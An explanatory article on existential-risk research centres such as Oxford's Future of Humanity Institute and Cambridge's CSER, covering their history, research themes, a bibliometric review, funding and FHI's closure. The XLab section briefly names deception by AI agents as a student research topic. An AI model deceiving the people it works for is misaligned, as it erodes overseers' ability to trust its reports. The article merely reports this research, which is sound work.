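# Academic research centres on existential risk: what they study, how they rank catastrophes and how they judge the long-term future

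## What are existential-risk research centres, and where did they come from?

Existential-risk research centres are academic groups that study how humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects, and what could prevent that. The dangers they work on include nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts, large volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The field is small and young. Its two best-known centres opened at Oxford in 2005 and at Cambridge in 2012. Nearly everyone who joined them had trained in other fields, from moral philosophy to synthetic biology.

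### The basic terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 wrote of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, call this perhaps its most canonical definition. The plainest example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. Because the definition includes lost potential, it also covers some disasters with survivors. A collapse of civilisation that could never be reversed would count even if people lived on for thousands of years. Researchers call the event itself an *existential catastrophe* and use "risk" for the possibility that it happens.

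A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very great harm worldwide, from which humanity may recover. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population, though other authors use different thresholds. Even on the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza fell short of a tenth, killing 100 million people, which Sundaram and Mani put at 5.4% of everyone then alive.

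Most authors treat existential risks as the most extreme global catastrophic risks, but usage varies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, concentrates on catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm. Its director, Baum (2015), told online forum readers who found the name confusing that this focus is close to what some others mean by existential risk.

*Expected value* is a way of comparing choices whose results are uncertain. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results:

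EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, so by this measure it beats saving five people for certain.

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist might fund work against a pandemic that could end humanity before work on a disease that kills people today, because the pandemic would also prevent every later generation from existing. Much of the argument for longtermism relies on expected value. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasts another 10 million years on Earth, some 500 trillion people could still be born. If he was right, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives in expectation. Some critics see such calculations as a reason to distrust expected-value reasoning.

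### From the atomic bomb to a research field

Novelists imagined the end of humanity well before scientists studied it. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, which follows the sole survivor of a worldwide plague, appeared in 1826. Organisations concerned with existential risk began with the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. SJ Beard and Rachel Bronson tell their story in a chapter of Beard, Rees and colleagues' *The Era of Global Risk* (2023). In June 1945, project scientists in Chicago helped advance the Franck report, which foresaw a nuclear arms race and argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. Four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, they published the first issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Some of them also set up a federation in Washington to reach officials. The *Bulletin* stayed in Chicago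 and wrote for the public, because its founders thought politicians would act responsibly only under public pressure.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947. Martyl Langsdorf, an artist married to a Manhattan Project scientist, drew it for a cover, with the hands at seven minutes to midnight and midnight representing global destruction. It was only a picture until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon and the editor moved the hands to three minutes. They reached two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had exploded hydrogen bombs, and moved back to 17 in 1991, when the Cold War ended. Since 2007 the *Bulletin* has also formally considered climate change when setting the Clock. A former executive director, Kennette Benedict, calls the Clock a metaphor. The magazine's experts set it by judgement, and the minutes can't be converted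 into a probability.

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, mostly through slow death from radioactive contamination. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, which let scientists on both sides of the Cold War talk to each other and did background work for several arms-control treaties. Russell also helped to found the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British pressure group. When he judged that the press was getting used to the group, he helped to found the Committee of 100 to commit civil disobedience.

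Concern spread from the bomb to other hazards. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used the first computer models of the whole world system to project population, pollution and resource use. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sunlight. Their work helped to prompt research on *nuclear winter*, the idea that soot from cities burned in a nuclear war could also block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In 2003 the cosmologist Martin Rees surveyed such threats in his book *Our Final Century* and gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think this estimate has little scientific value, but they grant that the book drew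 attention to the subject.

These scientists mostly started with a hazard they knew and traced its effects, say from war to firestorms to soot to famine, then asked governments to break the chain. They had no common account of why such different disasters belonged together. Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks" supplied one, and Beard and Torres date the field from it, although they also credit earlier work by the philosopher John Leslie. Earlier writers had mostly counted the dead, but Bostrom judged a disaster by what would be lost across the whole future. On that scale even the worst wars and epidemics so far are, in his words, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Many people who now work in the field do not accept this large moral claim, but it gave them a single subject.

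### Four foundings

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, at first for three years, with money from a donor, James Martin. The fullest account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), an insider who admits that it is not unbiased. Sandberg finds it surprising that the institute ever started. Academic funders like topics with prestige, a track record and a home discipline, and FHI's topics had none of these. In its early years the institute employed three salaried researchers besides the director, and they sometimes took on less relevant research to bring in money. Even so, in 2008 a conference and a book, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, brought together specialists who had been working on separate dangers.

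The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) grew out of professional risk analysis. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main scholarly body for the study of risk in general. GCRI is not part of a university and describes itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank that connects scholars with decision-makers in government and industry.

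Sources differ on whether the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge began in 2011 or 2012. In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer and co-founder of Skype, shared a taxi in Copenhagen and talked about global catastrophic risk. Tallinn told Price that, when he felt pessimistic, he rated an accident with AI as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price introduced him to Rees, and the three decided to set up a centre. *CSER's 10 Year Anniversary* (2021) dates the centre from the taxi conversation, and Sundaram and Mani, who work there, also give 2011. CSER's *About us* page says the three founders set out to create it in 2012, and Sandberg also gives 2012. That is the better date for the founding, though the first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015.

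The founders had somewhat different aims. Tallinn recalled that one vision was a centre close to the British government, another was a centre that would raise the topic's influence in the world, and a third was a place for deep academic research. They agreed that the subject needed respectability. When the University of Cambridge announced the proposal, Price conceded that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction, but said this was part of the point, because if a risk is real, the danger is greater when serious people feel unable to study it.

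Hilary Greaves founded the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), the last of these centres, at Oxford in 2018. She is a philosopher who had moved from the philosophy of physics to moral philosophy to have more impact on the world. GPI's philosophers and economists studied which problems people should work on first if they want to do good, a more general question than extinction. Much of their work concerned whether anyone can predictably improve the very long-term future. Both GPI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) have since closed, FHI on 16 April 2024.

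### Centres, institutes, funders and campaigners

FHI, CSER and GPI were all university centres. Such a centre hires through its university and uses its name, which matters in a field that outsiders have often seen as doom-mongering. In 2011 Tallinn named reputation as one of the field's three problems, along with money and talent, and ten years later CSER thought that having "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" in one title had helped. The drawback is that the university also decides how quickly the centre may hire and spend.

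Independent institutes such as GCRI do similar research without a university's backing or rules, and a group can move from one kind to the other. The Centre for the Governance of AI began in 2017 as a programme inside FHI. It left Oxford in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions, according to Sandberg.

Funders pay for the research and usually do little of it themselves. They have included public bodies such as the European Research Council and charitable foundations, above all Open Philanthropy, which became FHI's most important source of money. Campaign groups try to change public opinion or policy directly. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament is the classic example, and the climate protest movement Extinction Rebellion is a recent one.

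These kinds of organisation overlap. The Future of Life Institute, an independent body founded in 2014, has made research grants and organised influential conferences on AI. CSER is a research centre, but its list of aims puts reducing the risk of extinction and collapse ahead of studying it.

### Three waves, and how far to trust them

Beard and Torres divide the field's history into three waves, which differ in how researchers define their terms, what they value, how they classify risks and which methods they use. They place the novelists and the worried physicists before the first wave, in a period they call prehistory.

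Beard and Torres's first wave consists of Bostrom's paper and the research around it. This work was committed to total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that adds to the sum of well-being in the universe, so a larger population of people with good lives is better than a smaller one. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Anyone who holds both views would see extinction as a great loss, but the technologies that could bring about the future they hope for, such as gene editing and superintelligent machines, are among those that could destroy humanity first. Beard and Torres think these commitments held the field back, because most people do not want a galaxy full of posthumans and will find a discipline that seems to require one absurd.

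The second wave, which includes GPI, came with effective altruism, a movement that grew from 2009 and tries to work out how to do as much good as possible. Effective altruists did not need to be transhumanists. They compared problems by how important, neglected and tractable each one was, and many concluded that the long-term future scored well on all three. They made expected-value reasoning central to the field and brought in a lot of money.

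In the third wave, ecologists, earth scientists, and specialists in disasters and public policy shifted their focus from single hazards to the systems that hazards affect. They ask why a society is vulnerable as well as what might harm it. For example, a volcanic eruption is far more dangerous if the world's food supply cannot withstand a few summers of reduced sunlight. Baum wrote an early paper of this kind in 2014 with the earth-system modeller Itsuki Handoh, and CSER became a main centre for the approach. Many of these researchers want to protect people now alive and their children from disaster, not to maximise future value.

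The scheme helps explain why two researchers who both say "existential risk" may be worried about quite different things, but it is only a rough guide. Beard and Torres say that the waves are neither cohesive groups nor successive stages, and that many scholars have moved between them. In their account, which runs to 2020, effective altruists with longtermist convictions still made up a large part of the field, maybe a significant majority, so the systems researchers had joined them without displacing them. Torres is also a participant in this history, having coined "agential risk", a concept the chapter places in the third wave.

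Even the numbering of the waves varies between accounts. Sundaram and Mani place Bostrom in the second wave, which in effect makes the worried physicists the first. The waves then run neatly from scientists to philosophers to systems researchers. But this numbering also groups Bostrom's transhumanists with the effective altruists, who used much of the same arithmetic but often came to the subject through donating to fight malaria.

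## What does each centre study?

A few organisations produce much of the research on existential risk. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) found that many of the field's most prolific authors were affiliated with FHI, CSER, GCRI or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The paper's list does not include GPI, which studied existential risk as part of a wider subject.

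The centres share ideas and sometimes staff, but their research starts from different questions. Researchers at FHI looked for important topics that almost nobody was studying. Researchers at CSER study particular dangers and what governments and companies can do about them. Those at GPI started by asking how to choose between good causes, and those at GCRI started from risk analysis.

### Future of Humanity Institute

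FHI's first major project was on the ethics of cognitive enhancement, which means using technology to improve memory, attention or reasoning. Its researchers worked on it with Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics between 2006 and 2008, with European Union money. According to Sandberg, the institute gradually developed three interests: technologies that could change the human condition, risks that threaten humanity's future, and methods for thinking well about such uncertain matters. By 2010 the group had decided that enhancement would probably matter less over the coming years than catastrophic risk and AI, and most of them moved on to other topics.

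Moves like this were normal at FHI. In 2006 Bostrom called its agenda "opportunistic", meaning that the institute took up whichever questions were open to analysis and would most help humanity if answered. Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Someone noticed a neglected topic and worked on it, sheltered from ordinary academic pressures, until there were results to show. Other people then joined in, and FHI stopped working on the topic once it could continue elsewhere. One such topic was whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy would behave like the original. FHI held a workshop on it in 2007 and published a technical roadmap in 2008. Many of the original participants met again in Oxford in 2023 to review progress. Sandberg admits that the field is still small, but he thinks many of the speculations of 2007 have become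 practical.

The institute's most distinctive subject was *macrostrategy*, the study of how large choices made now affect humanity's prospects over the very long term. In his "vulnerable world hypothesis" of 2019, for example, Bostrom argued that there may be a level of technology at which a civilisation will almost certainly suffer devastation unless it has first achieved the right kind of global coordination. Suppose that anyone could build a bomb as powerful as a nuclear weapon at home from ordinary materials. Almost everyone might refrain, but out of billions of people, the few who didn't would be enough to cause devastation. If the hypothesis is right, a society that keeps inventing things without such coordination will eventually invent something it can't survive. Nobody can test the hypothesis directly, because it concerns inventions that don't exist yet.

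*Superintelligence* (2014) began as a chapter on AI in a book about existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009. AI safety and governance later became two of the institute's main subjects. A biosafety team formed after FHI's funding grew. In early 2020 the team warned colleagues about the new coronavirus and told them to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that gave officials in several countries tailored analysis and reached 10,000 users a day. In ethics, one team worked on how to value future populations of different sizes, and a late programme studied what people would owe AI systems capable of feeling. Sandberg ran a programme, Grand Futures, that studied the physical limits on what any future intelligence could achieve.

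Some of FHI's work was closer to ordinary business. The reinsurance company Amlin, which insures other insurers, came to FHI worried that most of the industry relied on the same few imperfect catastrophe models, so an error in one could hurt every company at once. In 2015 the collaboration produced a scoring system for this kind of systemic risk. Sandberg calls the project useful but not a natural fit.

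FHI published a lot for its size. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Later its members wrote more for officials and the public. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) introduced existential risk to a wide readership, and in 2021 FHI staff helped to write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could withstand extreme risks. Sandberg cites invitations to speak to Parliament and the United Nations, and a quotation from Ord's book in a prime minister's speech, as evidence of influence. These show that politicians were listening, but it is much harder to establish whether any risk fell as a result, and Sandberg does not try to measure it.

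### Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) says it studies biological risks, environmental risks, risks from AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general. In January 2025 the menu on CSER's *Events* page divided the work into seven themes, including global systemic risk, global justice and "a science of global risk".

The centre's researchers have held more than thirty workshops, on subjects such as the Biological Weapons Convention and gene drives, a technique for spreading a chosen gene through a whole wild population. They also run horizon scans, in which a group of experts lists and ranks developments that may soon become important, and one of these dealt with biological engineering. These exercises are meant to identify dangers before there are enough data to study them in the usual way, but the results depend heavily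 on who takes part.

According to Jehn and colleagues, a 2018 study by Shahar Avin, Martin Rees and other CSER researchers classified catastrophes by which critical systems they damage, how the harm spreads around the world, and how attempts to prevent or limit it fail. A very large volcanic eruption, for example, damages food production, the harm spreads through the atmosphere, and people starve if nobody has planned for several bad harvests. Classified this way, an eruption closely resembles a nuclear winter, although geologists study one and weapons experts the other. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), the centre's director, S. M. Amadae, says that eruptions, climate change and nuclear winter can all lead to hunger, so one measure may help against several of them.

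Amadae, a political scientist, took over CSER in March 2025. The *Sonja Amadae* page of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the Cambridge body that houses CSER and two AI research centres, lists her research interests as nuclear war, climate change and collective action, and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. Nuclear weapons have been a visible part of CSER's public work under her. In May 2026 Cambridge helped to launch an open course on them, according to the University of Cambridge's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'* page. The centre's 2026 conference focused on governance, and C2D3's call for posters, *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk*, announced sessions on climate breakdown, AI and other technology, and threats to health.

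CSER's staff also try to put their findings to use. Physics Today describes a project on a bond index that would help large investors see where their money goes, so they could choose not to fund fossil fuels or AI. Other researchers have spent time inside government agencies, advising on arms control and online regulation. The centre has also joined role-playing exercises with military leaders, to show them how easily they can make decisions that raise the risk of conflict. Amadae says it was "eye-opening" how readily the participants agreed to buy more kinds of weapons, though one person's impression of an exercise doesn't show how the same officers would act in a real crisis. Rees worries most about engineered pandemics and the breakdown of electricity and internet networks. He says a lone person in a laboratory could make a pathogen, and he does not know how to remove that risk without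 intrusive surveillance. Bostrom raised much the same problem in his vulnerable world paper.

CSER now also teaches a one-year master's degree, the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, which it launched in 2025 with about 30 students from 14 countries. They had studied subjects including mathematics, medicine and politics, and have gone on to work in areas including finance, the civil service and think tanks. According to the University of Cambridge, students take two core modules, at least four electives that change with the interests of the staff, and a short module on methods for studying the future. A dissertation of up to 12,000 words counts for half the mark, two essays of up to 5,000 words make up another 40%, and the rest comes from a shorter essay and a seminar presentation. The university also lists teaching the pitfalls of irresponsible research among the degree's aims. These pitfalls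 matter in this field because a careless paper could frighten people for no reason or give someone a dangerous idea.

A PhD in the same subject will follow in October 2027. The University of Cambridge expects students to work across disciplines while building expertise in one area, such as public health or AI governance. Until now, most people who wanted a doctorate on existential risk have had to take it in an established discipline and persuade a supervisor there that the topic belonged.

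### Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) described its mission as tackling unresolved questions that matter to people who want to do the most good, counting no one's interests for more because of who they are. It worked in philosophy, economics and, later, psychology until it closed in July 2025. GPI also wanted other academics to take up these questions, so it relied on ordinary academic activities: journal articles, working papers, twenty workshops, two lecture series, and a programme that prepared young economists for doctoral study. People from that programme went on to Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and other leading departments.

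Much of the philosophy concerned cases where expected-value reasoning leads to strange conclusions. *Fanaticism* is the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can be better than the certainty of a large one. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, so by that measure it is better than saving 900 people for certain, even though it will almost surely save nobody. This matters for existential risk because calculations like Sagan's have the same form. *Cluelessness* is the worry that the long-run effects of almost any act are so hard to foresee that perhaps nobody can say which act is best.

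GPI's staff both defended longtermism and produced some of the most careful criticism of it, though people sometimes treat the institute as the home of longtermism. Its founder, Hilary Greaves, and William MacAskill wrote *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, while their colleague David Thorstad published a paper challenging the idea that lowering existential risk has astronomical value. Among other staff, Hayden Wilkinson wrote *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) and Jacob Barrett wrote *In Defence of Moderation* (2024).

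GPI's economists built models, such as the one Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner used in *Existential Risk and Growth* to examine how economic growth and existential risk affect each other. Faster growth can bring dangerous technologies sooner, but richer people can also afford to spend more on safety and may be more willing to. Such a model makes the argument exact, so readers can see which assumption the result depends on, though not whether the assumptions hold. Other GPI economists studied falling populations, charitable giving, and how policymakers use evidence.

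The psychologists studied what people believe. Lucius Caviola and his co-authors asked how bad and how likely people think human extinction is, and how important they think it is to prevent it. Another of their papers, *Crying Wolf*, examined whether people damage their own reputations by warning about risks to society, a question relevant to everyone in this field.

### Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

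Seth Baum, who co-founded GCRI with Tony Barrett, has done much of its research. He and David Denkenberger of ALLFED have published more documents than anyone else in the literature that Jehn and colleagues examined. Baum has written about definitions, climate, food supply and the long-term future. In 2018 he and Barrett wrote a paper on how to build an integrated assessment of global catastrophic risk, which would consider the different risks together.

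A 2013 paper by Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra is a clear example of the institute's approach. It concerned *stratospheric aerosol injection*, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles high into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles fall out after a while, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or a pandemic brought society down and the spraying stopped, the warming that the particles had been holding back would arrive within a short time, and the survivors would face a second disaster. Baum and his colleagues called this a double catastrophe. They traced a chain of events across two subjects that specialists usually study separately, although describing such a chain does little to show how probable each link is. In 2018, Andy Parker and Peter Irvine examined the danger of a sudden stop and judged it to be low.

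Baum has also pointed out problems with using the geological record to estimate natural risks. Researchers can use rocks to estimate roughly how often very large volcanoes have erupted. But no supervolcano has erupted since people came to depend on worldwide trade for their food, so researchers can't use the record to predict what the next one would do.

### Chicago and Stanford

Only a handful of centres study several existential risks at once, according to Physics Today. Centres more often concentrate on one, such as nuclear war or climate change.

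The physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago a few years after the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began. Holz told Physics Today that people who worry about AI generally worry about it in combination with something else, such as control of nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or disinformation, and that understanding these dangers requires looking at how they connect. So far, XLab has mainly trained students. It offers an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and a ten-week summer research fellowship, which has taken more than 100 students since 2022. Fellows have studied how to deter a nuclear-armed Iran, the effects of nuclear winter on the climate, wastewater testing for signs of a pandemic, and deception by AI agents. Holz wants to create a new discipline, and the laboratory plans to offer a degree eventually.

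The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative also puts a good deal of effort into students and events. Its symposium on 3 April 2026 dealt with emerging technologies, and all the in-person places filled in advance, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security. *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed the topics as AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats, and said that new student research would be presented for the first time. Stephen Luby, a public-health physician and one of the initiative's founders, is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms. He reasons that if it can make money in normal times, it could be ready to expand when food runs short.

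### What the published literature covers

The centres' descriptions of themselves indicate what their researchers hope to do. To find out what the field has published, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, on 3 July 2024 for all documents that used the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437.

They sorted these by *bibliographic coupling*, a method that treats two papers as similar when they cite the same works. People who study the same question tend to read the same literature, so the reference lists give a rough picture of who belongs with whom. Famous works cause a difficulty here, because papers on quite different subjects cite them. Jehn and colleagues dealt with this by *fractional counting*, which gives a shared reference less weight the more often papers in the dataset cite it:

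strength of link between A and B = 1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + … + 1/cₙ

Here n is the number of references that papers A and B share and, for each shared reference, c is the number of papers in the dataset that cite it. If two papers both cite a classic that 198 other papers also cite, and an obscure article that no other paper cites, the strength of their link is 1/200 + 1/2, or 0.505. Almost all of that comes from the obscure article, which is a much better sign than the classic that the two papers are about the same thing.

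A program then looked for groups of strongly linked papers. Jehn and colleagues dropped documents with few or no links to the rest and groups of five papers or fewer. They also read titles and abstracts, and voted to remove groups whose papers used the words in another sense, such as the threat an illness poses to one patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

| Cluster | What its papers discuss |
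|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, ways to estimate probabilities, duties to future generations, space settlement |
| Artificial intelligence | Kinds of AI risk, arguments that people overstate it, near-term harms, the moral status of AI systems |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to catastrophe, security, the dangers of responses such as solar geoengineering |
| Governance | Global institutions and treaties, the role of innovation, the law and legitimacy of geoengineering |
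| Pandemics | COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks, public attitudes to risk, diseases that pass from animals to people |
| Transhumanism | Whether to alter human beings to make them more moral, longer lifespans |
| Global resilience and food security | Food supply after a loss of sunlight or electricity, unusual foods, island refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Linked crises, supply chains, planning for the worst case |
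| Reasoning and risk | Biases in judging rare dangers, the influence of science fiction |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, horizon scans, research open to misuse |

The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention existential risk only in passing, but a separate collection that researchers had checked by hand for relevance shows the same trend. The annual total fell in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had dropped other work to deal with COVID-19. Before 2010 most papers were about foundations or governance. The subjects have since become more varied, and the food cluster began only in 2015.

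AI is the largest subject, with around a quarter of the publications in most years, and climate change is a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster, although worry about nuclear weapons started the tradition. By contrast, when Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the United Nations' digital library for mentions of existential hazards, 69% of those they found concerned nuclear war. Ecological collapse and asteroids are also scarce in the dataset of publications.

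The search undercounts research on nuclear war because it could only find documents that used the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Scholars have studied nuclear war since 1945, long before anyone spoke of global catastrophic risk, and they mostly publish without using either term. The search even missed a paper by Jehn himself, on how seaweed could feed people after a nuclear war, because it used neither. The climate change cluster likewise contains mainly work by catastrophic-risk researchers and little by the many climate scientists who study extreme warming. Only two of its papers examine what an existential risk from climate change would be. Most of the pandemic papers, too, use "existential risk" loosely to mean something very bad.

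For AI, the count is probably too low for a different reason. Much of the technical work appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which OpenAlex does not cover. In 2022 Kirchner and colleagues gathered such research from many sources and found that only a small fraction had appeared through the usual academic channels. The ranking therefore measures what people write about in formal publications that use the field's vocabulary, not how much research the world does on each danger.

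The sorting method also missed some relevant work. About half the documents in the search results shared too few references with the others to join the main group, sometimes because OpenAlex's reference lists were incomplete. Jehn and colleagues checked these by hand and recovered several important works, including Beard, Rees and colleagues' *The Era of Global Risk* and a well-known critique of the field by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Kemp also co-wrote the review, and most of his co-authors had published on catastrophic risk before. They therefore knew the literature well, but they also decided which clusters belonged to it.

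About 60% of the publications come from authors in the United States and the United Kingdom. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute substantially, but few authors work outside rich OECD countries. About 75% of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. The food cluster has the largest imbalance, at about 85% men, while the pandemic and biotechnology clusters are the closest to even. A program guessed each author's gender from their first name, which is accurate enough for averages but sometimes wrong about individuals. OpenAlex records an author's university but usually not the centre within it, so it is impossible to tell from these data how much of Cambridge's output came from CSER.

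## How do funders, universities and the make-up of the field shape the agendas?

The centres in this field get most of their money from grants and donations, but those at universities also need the university's permission to spend it. FHI had too little money in its early years and took on research it might not otherwise have chosen. Later it had more money than Oxford would let it use, and the university closed it in 2024. GPI, which was in the same faculty and had the same main donor, closed fifteen months later. CSER, at Cambridge, is still open.

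### What donors paid for

Between 2005 and 2016, 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, which James Martin had endowed. Another 20% came from the reinsurer Amlin and the rest from private donors. FHI had done some less relevant work to win academic grants, and Sandberg quotes someone there who worried that private donors would hold this against it.

Money became easier to find after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. The next year, FHI researchers received $1.8 million from a Future of Life Institute programme that Elon Musk funded. The Oxford Times reported that a grant from that year was meant to make FHI the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human machines. Open Philanthropy, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving, then became FHI's main donor. The donation behind its 2018 grant was then the largest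 in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Sandberg says the money was unrestricted, so the staff could expand wherever they thought they could do the most good.

The table shows the main grants with published sums. The figures come from Sandberg, Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute* and later notices, and the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).

| Centre | Funder and date | Amount | Purpose |
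|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford Martin School, 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
| FHI | Oxford Martin School, 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change |
| FHI | Amlin, 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| FHI | Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.8 million | AI research |
| FHI | European Research Council | €2 million | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
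| FHI | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| FHI | Open Philanthropy, 2018 | £13.3 million | Unrestricted expansion |
| GPI | Open Philanthropy, 2018 | £2.4 million over five years | Staff, office, visitors, seminars |
| GPI | Open Philanthropy, 2020 | $3.3 million | More early-career fellows |
| GPI | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | £2.4 million over four years | General support |
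| GPI | Open Philanthropy, 2023 | £2.1 million | Operating costs |
| GPI | Open Philanthropy, after 2023 award | £2.4 million | Operating costs |
| CSER | Future of Life Institute, published 2023 | $1 million | Included a five-year post for a director |

Open Philanthropy paid for people and running costs at GPI. The 2018 grant, for instance, was for three early-career fellows in philosophy or economics, two operations staff and a bigger office. The five awards in the table total about $15.3 million at the exchange rates in the notices, and Open Philanthropy made at least one more, in August 2022.

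Open Philanthropy changed how it classified its support for GPI. In 2018 it filed the grant under its interest in effective altruism. In 2021 it said it aimed to expand the community of researchers studying humanity's long-run future, and by 2023 it was counting GPI as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. It described GPI's research as "foundational" in all the notices, though, so it may have changed the labels only because it had reorganised its own giving.

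Some funding was specifically for AI from the start. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, gave £10 million for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016, based at Cambridge with FHI as a partner. Jaan Tallinn co-founded CSER and has also donated to it.

### How FHI closed

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and was running out of desk space. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and fundraising. The journalist Tom Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the faculty sometimes relaxed the hiring freeze after negotiation, but by June 2022 headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. A large part of the £13.3 million was never spent.

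The university has said very little in public. In a statement to the Oxford Times, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close FHI. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI.

People who worked at FHI mostly blame the faculty. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and says it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The university's bureaucracy also limited research. Jan Kulveit, who led FHI's COVID-19 forecasting project, wanted to extend it to the whole world and warn about a possible second wave. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the university's rules made the grant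 too hard to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the project did not expand.

Ough also found people who thought FHI had been difficult to host. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before he helped to start CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty paid the monthly bills. These lapses sound minor, but by then FHI was bigger than the faculty it belonged to, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, also thinks the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

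Sandberg accepts some of the blame. He says FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would react to its messages. He also thinks it kept its informal structure too long as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, made similar points when he resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but told him that he delegated badly and had put his own research before relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set FHI back by about a year.

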